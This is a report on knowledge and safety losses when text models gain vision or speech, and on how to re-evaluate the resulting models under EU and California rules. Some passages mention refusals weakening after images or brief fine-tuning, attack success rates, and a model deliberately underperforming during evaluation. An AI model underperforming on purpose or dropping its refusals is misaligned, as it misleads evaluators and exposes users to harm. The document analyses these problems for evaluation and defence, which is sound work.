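Both restricted methods led to much less forgetting in all three models. On LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the down matrix hardly reduced the gain in new skills, while training only attention reduced it by about 7 points compared with training the whole language model. The gap was widest for clocks. In the default order, the attention-only version read 53% of them correctly, compared with 74% for the version with trained MLPs.

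The size of the loss depends partly on which stage comes last in the training sequence. The LLaVA-OneVision column averages the results of three stage orders. Full training lost 10.9 points in the default order, so the average loss in the other two must have been about 36 points. One of those two ended with counting, so no later stage could undo the drift.

Studies disagree about which layers to freeze. Zhu, Gong and colleagues found that most of the drift arose in the last few layers, and that freezing the last five of 28 prevented much of the forgetting and hardly slowed learning. Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers, which raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, twice the best result of any other method they tried. Each result may hold only in its own setting, because Zheng's old and new tasks used the same kind of question, whereas the visual skills in Zhu and Gong's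 study called for very different kinds of answer.

### A lower learning rate

A simpler option is to change every weight by less. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* that this is usually enough. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to choose the right label for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, then tested it with familiar and unfamiliar questions, each paired with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image. The table gives its accuracy before and after training the language model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

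| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question ("What is the class of this image?") | 75.3 → 86.7 | 86.8 → 87.9 |
| Unfamiliar questions | 53.4 → 43.0 | 61.8 → 60.3 |

At ten times that rate, accuracy on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images fell by 33.6 points instead of 1.5. Accuracy on the familiar question with unfamiliar images fell by 16.6 points instead of rising. (The paper labels this second set of changes as unfamiliar questions about familiar images, but the numbers match the cell for the familiar question with unfamiliar images.) The higher rate improved accuracy on the ImageNet task itself by only 0.2 points.

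Zhu, Gong and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision's language model at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the losses they found too. However, Li and colleagues' results may not carry over to the step that turns a text model into a multimodal one, because they started from finished vision-language models, which had little left to learn about images in general. They also didn't run any text-only tests. In Colasurdo and colleagues' experiments with image generation, a lower rate reduced the damage but also stopped the model from learning the new style.

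### Where the lower rate failed

At the lower rate, accuracy still fell by 10.4 points on ImageWikiQA, which asks unfamiliar questions about familiar images. Each question shows an ImageNet picture and asks for a fact about its subject, such as a species' habitat. Of the tests in this design, ImageWikiQA comes closest to measuring factual recall from an image.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having learned to choose the name of the pictured object, whatever the question. To test this, they replaced one wrong option with that name. The change reduced accuracy from 53% to 42% before fine-tuning and from 43% to under 6% after it, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

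That habit can't directly explain the original 10-point drop, though, because the unaltered questions don't offer the object's name as an option. Some of that drop could come from lost knowledge or a more general failure to read the question.

Mixing in other data largely solved the problem. When half of the training examples came from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, ImageWikiQA accuracy improved markedly and ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point. Adding flower-labelling examples hardly helped, because the task is the same with different pictures. Adding questions that required reading text helped more. The variety of questions, not the extra images, apparently protected the model.

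### LoRA and frozen language models

Li and colleagues found that LoRA gave similar results to a low learning rate. With LoRA, accuracy on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images fell by 3.0 points, and accuracy on the ImageNet task was half a point lower than with the most aggressive training.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues had much less success applying LoRA to the MLPs of LLaVA-OneVision. After training on all five skills, the model averaged 72.2 on the other benchmarks, slightly below the 72.8 they got by training the MLPs directly. It also learned less, reading only 34% of the clocks correctly. Their LoRA update had about half a billion trainable parameters, while Li and colleagues used a rank of 8, which allows a far smaller change. The speech studies showed the same pattern.

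Freezing the whole language model protects its answers to typed questions, but training only the connector limits what the model can learn. It raised LLaVA-OneVision's scores on new skills by an average of just 2.3 points. The drawback was smaller for ImageNet labels, where Li and colleagues found that training only the connector scored 2 to 5 points lower than training the language model.

A multimodal model can also fail badly on image tasks when its language model is frozen. Zhu, Gong and colleagues trained only the encoder and connector of LLaVA-NeXT, and its average on the eight benchmarks fell from 59.8 to 8.2 after the bird stage and to 2.3 after the counting stage. It scored zero on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, so it had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The average recovered to 44.7 after the medical-question stage and 55.0 after the text-reading stage. The language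 model's weights never changed, so the drop cannot be due to knowledge lost from them.

### How much text to mix in

Replay works directly on the model's outputs, because the model keeps practicing ordinary text answers on examples without images. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these text-only examples to include. They used LLaVA's two stages to train two Llama backbones that had no instruction tuning. The second stage always had 186,000 examples from the same two collections. Only the share of text-only examples varied, and it was 6% (as in LLaVA-1.5), 25% (as in Cambrian-1, another open vision-language model) or 75% (the mixture they recommend).

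| Backbone | Training | Text average (%) | Visual average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Stage one only | 58.8 | 42.6 |
| | 6% text | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| | 25% text | 63.2 | 58.6 |
| | 75% text | 64.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stage one only | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| | 6% text | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| | 25% text | 67.8 | 62.6 |
| | 75% text | 71.6 | 62.3 |

Stage one leaves the backbone unchanged, so the first row for each model shows the backbone's own text scores. With 75% text, both models beat their backbones on text and did about as well on images as they did with 25% text. The text-heavy mixture also used fewer tokens, 60 million compared with 117 million for the mixture with 6% text, because each image takes up 576 tokens.

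These gains don't show that the models gained or kept knowledge. The smaller backbone's MMLU score rose from 24.1%, no better than guessing, to 49.0% after training with 75% text. Much of that material must already have been stored in the model, which then learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Under the image-heavy mixtures, the largest loss was on CosmosQA, where the smaller model fell from 67.8% to 47.6% with 6% text. Tu, Ni and colleagues describe the losses under these mixtures as knowledge erosion, but CosmosQA supplies a passage to read, so that fall is weak evidence about stored facts.

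The visual tests may also understate how much visual ability a model loses when it trains on fewer images. They included ScienceQA and MMMU, which models can often answer without the picture, but no tests of reading documents or charts. When Tu, Ni and colleagues increased the share of text in steps of 12.5 percentage points, the first step sharply improved both text and visual scores. Text scores kept rising, while visual scores peaked and then slipped slightly. A modest share of varied text therefore looks like the safest choice, and a larger share suits developers who care most about text performance.

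### Merging two sets of weights

A developer who already has a damaged model can try to repair it without any training. Model merging combines the weights of the backbone and the derived model, and its simplest form is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{backbone}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{derived}} = \theta_{\text{backbone}} + \alpha\Delta$$

$\theta$ is a model's weights, and $\Delta$ is the change that multimodal fine-tuning made to them. Suppose three weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 in the backbone and 0.90, −0.18 and 0.07 in the derived model. The changes are then 0.40, 0.02 and −0.03. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of each change is kept, so the merged weights are 0.70, −0.19 and 0.085. The merged model is the same as the backbone when $\alpha$ is 0 and the same as the derived model when $\alpha$ is 1.

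Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original backbone's might undo most of the damage while keeping most of the new skill, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights and so its behaviour isn't simply averaged too. A successful merge doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still held the lost knowledge, since the backbone's weights could have supplied it again. Recovery after training on unrelated material suggests that the model did still hold it, since that material couldn't have supplied it.

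Zhu, Gong and colleagues compared merging with other remedies on LLaVA-OneVision, using the default order of skills throughout. The first column of scores is the average on the five skills at the end of training, and the second is the average on the eight other benchmarks.

| Method | Five skills (%) | Other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| Train everything | 64.1 | 65.5 |
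| Train the MLPs | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| MLPs with LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| MLPs, then merge ($\alpha = 0.3$) | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| MLPs with distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| Keep the old MLPs and add trained copies | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| MLPs, down matrix frozen | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Attention only | 66.6 | 76.5 |

Merging and distillation recovered most of the loss but lowered scores on the new skills by a point or two. Distillation needs a second copy of the model during training and nearly halved the training speed. Adding trained copies of the MLPs was slower still. Freezing the down matrix did best overall, with the highest score on the new skills and almost no loss elsewhere, but a developer has to choose it before training begins.

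### Why copying back the backbone fails

In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) tested merging on two models that visual training had made worse at text. The Llama 3 version averaged 57.1% across seven text benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for its backbone. Half of that gap came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 75.6% to 55.2%. The Mistral version lost only 1.5 points on average, partly because it gained 7 on CommonsenseQA. Ratzlaff and colleagues had also found a fall in mathematics alongside a gain in common sense.

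The most obvious repair is to put back all the backbone's original weights and keep the trained encoder and connector. This restored the text scores exactly but reduced average visual accuracy from 64.8% to 48.6% for Llama 3 and from 63.1% to 32.5% for Mistral. The connector and language model had changed together during visual training, so the connector produces vectors suited to the changed weights, and the original weights don't work as well with them.

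Some of the visual loss came from a change in how the model responded. On ScienceQA, the repaired Mistral version scored 0%, well below what guessing would score. It sometimes replied that it couldn't see the image, and sometimes named things that were not among the options.

### Choosing which neurons to keep

Yu and Ananiadou noticed that visual training had changed a few neurons far more than the rest. A neuron here is a set of weights that act together, such as one row of an MLP's up matrix and the matching column of its down matrix. They guessed that the neurons with large changes held most of the new visual skill, and that many small changes elsewhere had damaged the text abilities. They scored neuron $i$ by adding up the sizes of the changes to its weights:

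$$C(i) = \sum_j |\Delta_{i,j}|$$

The Neuron-Fusion method first removes or shrinks most of the changes. It then restores the changes in the highest-scoring neurons, either in full or by scaling up what remains of them. If each weight in the earlier example belonged to a different neuron, the method might keep the change of 0.40 and drop the other two, giving weights of 0.90, −0.20 and 0.10.

The table shows the results for Llama 3, including GQA, a set of questions about the contents of photographs.

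| Version | Text average (%) | GSM8K (%) | Visual average (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived model | 57.1 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Backbone weights copied back | 62.9 | 75.6 | 48.6 | 37.2 |
| Weighted average | 61.4 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Neuron-Fusion | 61.9 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 58.2 |

Neuron-Fusion recovered more than four fifths of the average text loss and lowered average visual accuracy by less than a point. For Mistral, it raised the text average to 57.8%, above the backbone's 56.9%, because the merged model kept the gain on CommonsenseQA.

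However, it beat a plain weighted average by only about 0.3 points for each model when scores were averaged over text and vision. Every benchmark score in the paper is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test, and a lead that small could easily be chance with samples of that size. The visual average also obscures a drop of nearly 8 points in GQA accuracy, because a gain on ScienceQA partly offset it. Accuracy on GSM8K recovered only about 60% of its loss.

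### Which losses the remedies were tested for

Most of these remedies have evidence only from benchmark accuracy. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on text | Refusals | Calibration | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Gong and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
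| Tu, Ni and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only POPE |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Among the multimodal repairs in the table, only the one in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes with a test of refusals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to measure how often an attack got a harmful answer. The rate was 15.9% for the text model Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For three related vision models, it was 11.4% (Qwen2-VL), 34.1% (LLaVA-OneVision) and 36.0% (LLaVA-Video). The rate also rose in a larger model, from 1.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 11.2% for its vision version.

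Merging all four of the smaller models brought the rate back to 15.4%. The merge used a hand-chosen weight for the text model and gave more weight to the vision models whose parameters had changed more. An equal average of the same four had a rate of 20.4%, but with only 200 requests that difference could be chance. Like AdvBench, HarmBench has no harmless requests, so the merged model may have refused more often in general.

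The merged model also recovered its ability to follow instructions, scoring 58.1% on IFEval, compared with 58.2% for the text model and between 28.6% and 48.8% for the vision models. Reasoning recovered less fully, with the merged model scoring 57.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems and the text model 60.0%. Vision accuracy was slightly lower than Qwen2-VL's, by 1.3 points on MMMU and 1.8 points on a video benchmark.

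None of the six studies appears to report calibration. The nearest measure of how models handle false premises is POPE, the yes/no test about objects in pictures. Tu, Ni and colleagues' models with the 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 79.9% with 6% text, 82.6% with 25% and 81.8% with 75%, so the extra text did no obvious harm. But POPE's questions are neutrally worded, so they don't test for the kind of false premise that Gemma 3 accepted. In speech, Du and colleagues found that merging restored some of the truthfulness their model had lost.

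Zhu, Gong and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.3$ because it gave the best balance between new and old visual skills. A different value might be better for refusals or calibration, and developers could test other values without more training.

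## How safety evaluations should treat derived multimodal models

A developer that adds vision or speech to a text model usually already has safety results for the original model. These may cover how often the model refuses harmful requests, how much weapons knowledge it has and how easily users can mislead it. Repeating the tests costs money and delays the release, so the developer has a reason to treat the old results as valid for the derived model.

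The backbone's results for typed requests can carry over to the derived model if the language weights haven't changed and the rest of the system handles typed text as before. If training changed those weights, the developer should repeat the text tests. In either case, the backbone's results are weak evidence about requests that arrive with an image or as a recording.

### The case for reusing the backbone's results

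Good safety tests are slow and need scarce specialists. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models). They also expect evaluators to have expertise in that risk, such as a relevant PhD or three years of work experience. If a team repeats a test when it already knows the result, it has less time to evaluate models that nobody has examined.

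The argument for not repeating text-only tests is strongest when the language model's weights were frozen. If a typed request passes through exactly the same weights as before, a second test can only reproduce the first. The developer can confirm this with little effort by giving both models a few hundred typed prompts and checking that their token probabilities match. The system prompt and any filters around the model also have to be the same.

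When the language weights have changed, a developer can cite scores on text exams. The large Qwen models mostly scored within three points of their text counterparts. A change that small would rarely change a judgement about whether a model is dangerous, particularly if the developer had left a margin for error.

Reuse is also normal within a family of models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos imagines a developer training Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models together. In his example, if the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar protections to the smaller models, the smaller models need little further work. However, a smaller model in such a family generally does the same things less well, while a derived multimodal model can do something its backbone couldn't.

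### The case for testing again

A model's exam scores can stay level after multimodal fine-tuning even as it refuses fewer unsafe prompts. Ratzlaff and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B matched Vicuna on MMLU, but Zong and colleagues found that it complied with nearly three times as many unsafe typed prompts as Vicuna did. A developer who reused Vicuna's refusal results because the MMLU scores matched would have missed that change.

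Freezing a language model's weights preserves its behaviour only for inputs that consist entirely of typed text. An unrelated image made MiniGPT-4 refuse less often, although its language model was frozen. Speech can weaken refusals even more, as it did in LLaMA-Omni.

Adding a new type of input also allows requests that the backbone's evaluators could not have tested. For example, a user who doesn't know the names of the parts can photograph laboratory equipment and ask why a procedure isn't working. Tests that use only typed questions don't measure how much the model would help with such a request.

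The backbone's results also may not describe what users get when they send only text. Kim and colleagues point out that deployed products usually send text-only requests to the multimodal model, not to a separate text model. Once a developer starts routing requests this way, users no longer have access to the backbone that the developer originally tested.

Reusing the old results is therefore justified for typed requests to a frozen backbone, but the case for it is weak elsewhere. In those other cases, evaluators don't have to repeat every evaluation in full, because a smaller test that compares the two models directly can show which of the old results still hold.

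### A paired test

In a paired test, both models answer the same items. The backbone receives each item as plain text. The derived model receives it in three separate conversations: as plain text, as the same text with an irrelevant image, and as a picture or recording of the words.

The items should include closed-book questions about common and rare facts, with a confidence score for each answer. They should also include true and false claims, each worded both neutrally and insistently, along with unsafe requests and safe requests that sound alarming. The true claims and safe requests would catch a model that scores well on the rest by contradicting or refusing everything.

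For the irrelevant images, evaluators can follow Zhang and colleagues' approach in MultiTrust-X. They used several types of image and averaged the results over three images of each type, so that the outcome would not depend on a single picture.

The equivalent version of a text question should be a picture of the typed sentence or a recording of someone reading it, not a photograph of the subject. Evaluators can test photographs separately, after checking that the model can name what each one shows. Evaluators should also ask the model to transcribe each picture or recording, so they can count misread and misheard questions separately.

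Each row in the table compares two conditions. The cells give the likeliest explanations if the model does worse in the second.

| Comparison | Factual recall | Calibration | False premises | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with plain text → derived model with plain text | A lost fact or a new habit of answering | Training made confidence less reliable | Lost knowledge or general agreeableness if neutral wording also suffers; yielding to pressure if only insistent wording does | Greater readiness to answer if it answers more safe and unsafe requests; poorer recognition of harm if it answers only more unsafe ones |
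| Derived model with plain text → same text and an irrelevant image | A stored fact that the model fails to use when an image is present | Confidence depends on whether there is an image | Greater readiness to agree when an image is present | Refusals that depend on a text-only prompt |
| Derived model with plain text → picture or recording of the words | A stored fact that the model can't reach from this input, or a misread question | Confidence stays high when the model misreads or mishears | A premise that the model misses, or accepts more readily, in this format | Refusals that don't carry over to this input |

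Only the first row can show knowledge lost from the weights, because the other two rows compare a model with itself. Even there, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. To check, evaluators can repeat Zheng and colleagues' recovery test by briefly fine-tuning the model on half of the questions it failed, then testing it on the other half.

Evaluators should run both models with the same sampling settings, as Kim and colleagues did, but prompt each model in the conversation format it was trained on. They should also run the backbone twice on every item. Some of its answers will differ by chance, and evaluators need to know how many before they attribute changes to multimodal fine-tuning.

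### How many questions the test needs

Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the derived model misses 10 of every 100 questions that the backbone got right, and gets 5 right that the backbone missed, for a net drop of 5 points. Both models get the same result on the other 85, so those questions add no noise to the estimate of the change.

Let $b$ be the share of questions lost and $c$ the share gained. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

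$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

questions. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $b = 0.10$ and $c = 0.05$,

$$n = \frac{(0.759 + 0.323)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 470$$

If each model instead received its own random set of questions, every set would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

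where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. For a drop from 50% to 45%, that is about 1,560 questions per model, more than three times as many.

The advantage of pairing shrinks when more answers change. If 15% of the answers went from right to wrong in the derived model and 10% went from wrong to right, the net drop would still be 5 points, but detecting it would take about 780 paired questions.

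These numbers apply to each comparison separately, so 470 facts don't help measure refusals. The table above has 12 cells, and testing each at the 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Evaluators should choose the most important comparisons in advance or use a stricter significance threshold for each.

A test that finds no significant drop is not enough to justify reusing the original model's results, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose that, out of 470 questions, the fine-tuned model misses 33 that the original answered correctly and correctly answers 33 that the original missed. The net change is zero, with a 95% margin of about 3.4 points, so the test rules out only drops larger than 3.4 points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a drop it would accept, then check whether the results rule out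 a larger one. It should also read the 33 newly missed questions, since they may all concern the same subject.

Dangerous answers need a different calculation because they may be rare. If a model gives no harmful answer to 470 unsafe requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a product that receives millions of such requests would give thousands of harmful answers.

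### Low scores on dangerous knowledge

A lower score is a reason for concern on most of these measures, but on a test of knowledge about biological weapons it looks like an improvement. A developer might argue that multimodal fine-tuning had made the model less dangerous and that the backbone's results, if anything, overstated the new model's risk.

The argument fails if the knowledge is still in the weights, because brief fine-tuning may bring it back, as it did for Zheng and colleagues. Someone who wants to misuse the model can fine-tune it too, if its weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. If the backbone's weights are public, that person can use the backbone instead, so even a real loss of knowledge in the derived model doesn't prevent misuse.

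Keeping the weights private only partly solves the problem. Pixtral-Large recalled many more facts about pictured subjects when it reasoned before answering, and a user could ask for the same reasoning about a hazardous subject.

Samwald and colleagues therefore require evaluators to draw out as much of a model's ability as they can, and at least as much as the relevant malicious users could. They suggest methods such as fine-tuning and careful prompting. Evaluators must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and check for software faults or refusals that make it seem less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, because a model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may know the answer.

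The same standard makes sense for a derived model. A lower score is reassuring if it stays low after serious attempts to raise it with images and speech as well as text.

### What developers publish

A paired comparison naturally belongs in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and limitations. The three Qwen technical reports offer a partial version, comparing related text and multimodal models on exams, reasoning and following instructions. They show that the new model still does well at graduate-level science, but not whether it still refuses the requests its backbone refused.

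Meta announced that Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the language weights of Llama 3.1 unchanged, which supports reusing Llama 3.1's text results. Outsiders can check this claim because both sets of weights are public, but they cannot check a company's description of a closed model in the same way.

The most informative comparisons of refusals, such as Zong and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5 and its backbone, have come from outside AI companies. These comparisons require access to both models, so for closed models they depend on the developer.

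### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It adds stricter duties, including safety evaluations, for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

The legal effect of adding a modality depends on who adds it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company that adds vision to its own text model hasn't legally created a new model. It must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. Test results from before the change may no longer describe the model.

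Multimodal training can also move a model into the stricter group. When developers build on existing weights, the Commission includes the computation that produced those weights in the total. A model whose backbone took $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would exceed the threshold if multimodal training added $0.2 \times 10^{25}$.

A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the company can't determine or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

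Adding vision with a LLaVA-style recipe comes nowhere near these thresholds. The larger LLaVA-1.5 trained for about a day on eight A100 processors. In a worked example, the Commission assumes that an A100 can perform 300 trillion operations per second and spends half its capacity on useful work. On those assumptions, the training took

$$8 \times 86{,}400 \times 3 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 10^{20}$$

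operations, about 300 times fewer than the lower of the two fallback thresholds.

Much heavier multimodal training could also fall short. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so if a backbone had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, another company would have to train all of the backbone's weights on more than 6 trillion further tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training, which was unusually long, used about 4 trillion.

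The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the threshold is meant to apply only in exceptional cases. Companies that cross it mostly have to document the modification and its training data. They take on the full risk-assessment duties only if the original model had systemic risk.

The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests, though it is a reasonable guide to how much the model has learned. LLaVA's single day of training was enough to weaken Vicuna's refusals, and Zheng and colleagues removed Llama 2-Chat's with ten examples. The Commission says its guidelines aren't binding and its approach may change. The general test of a "significant change" could cover a new modality that took little computation to add, although the numerical indicator would not. A company that builds the modified model into a product may have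 separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

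### Reusing results under the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, deals more directly with the reuse of safety results. Providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's duties, but its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they expected those duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

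Under the Code, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
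2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures is likely to increase the risk materially.

The provider of a qualifying model can skip independent external evaluation for that risk. The provider has to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office and allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

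Adding a modality doesn't automatically disqualify a model, but it makes the first and third conditions harder to meet. The Code lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of systemic risk. For biological weapons, the provider would have to explain why the model's ability to help with photographs of laboratory work doesn't pose a materially different danger. The case might be easier to make for cyberattacks, which people can mostly plan and carry out in text. A drop in refusals would also count against the model, because it is a change in the model's tendencies.

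A derived model that has learned to give short answers may appear to satisfy the benchmark condition because it scores lower on a quick benchmark, even though it has lost no dangerous knowledge. The Code's rules on drawing out a model's full ability apply to the thorough evaluations, and it explicitly allows lighter tests elsewhere. A careful provider would apply those rules to these benchmarks as well.

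The Code also covers providers that update their own models. If further training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do, and so undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the provider must do a new assessment. When the change is deliberate, as adding vision would be, the provider must finish the assessment before release. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies, and a paired test would help identify that work. The comparison should include the original backbone as well as the latest version, because damage can accumulate over several training runs that each seem harmless.

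The report to the AI Office must describe how scores compare across model versions and test settings, so it could include this kind of comparison. The public may see much less of it, since the Code requires providers to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the derived models that researchers have compared with their backbones fall far below this threshold.

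A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law covers only extreme harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not cover increased credulity alone.

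The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial. Whether adding a modality calls for a new report therefore depends largely on each company's own criteria.

The required contents offer a partial clue. The report must list the kinds of output the model supports, but not the kinds of input. Adding speech output would therefore make an existing report incomplete, while teaching a text model to understand photographs wouldn't make the list of outputs out of date. Even if the company did publish a new report, the law wouldn't require it to include the backbone's scores.
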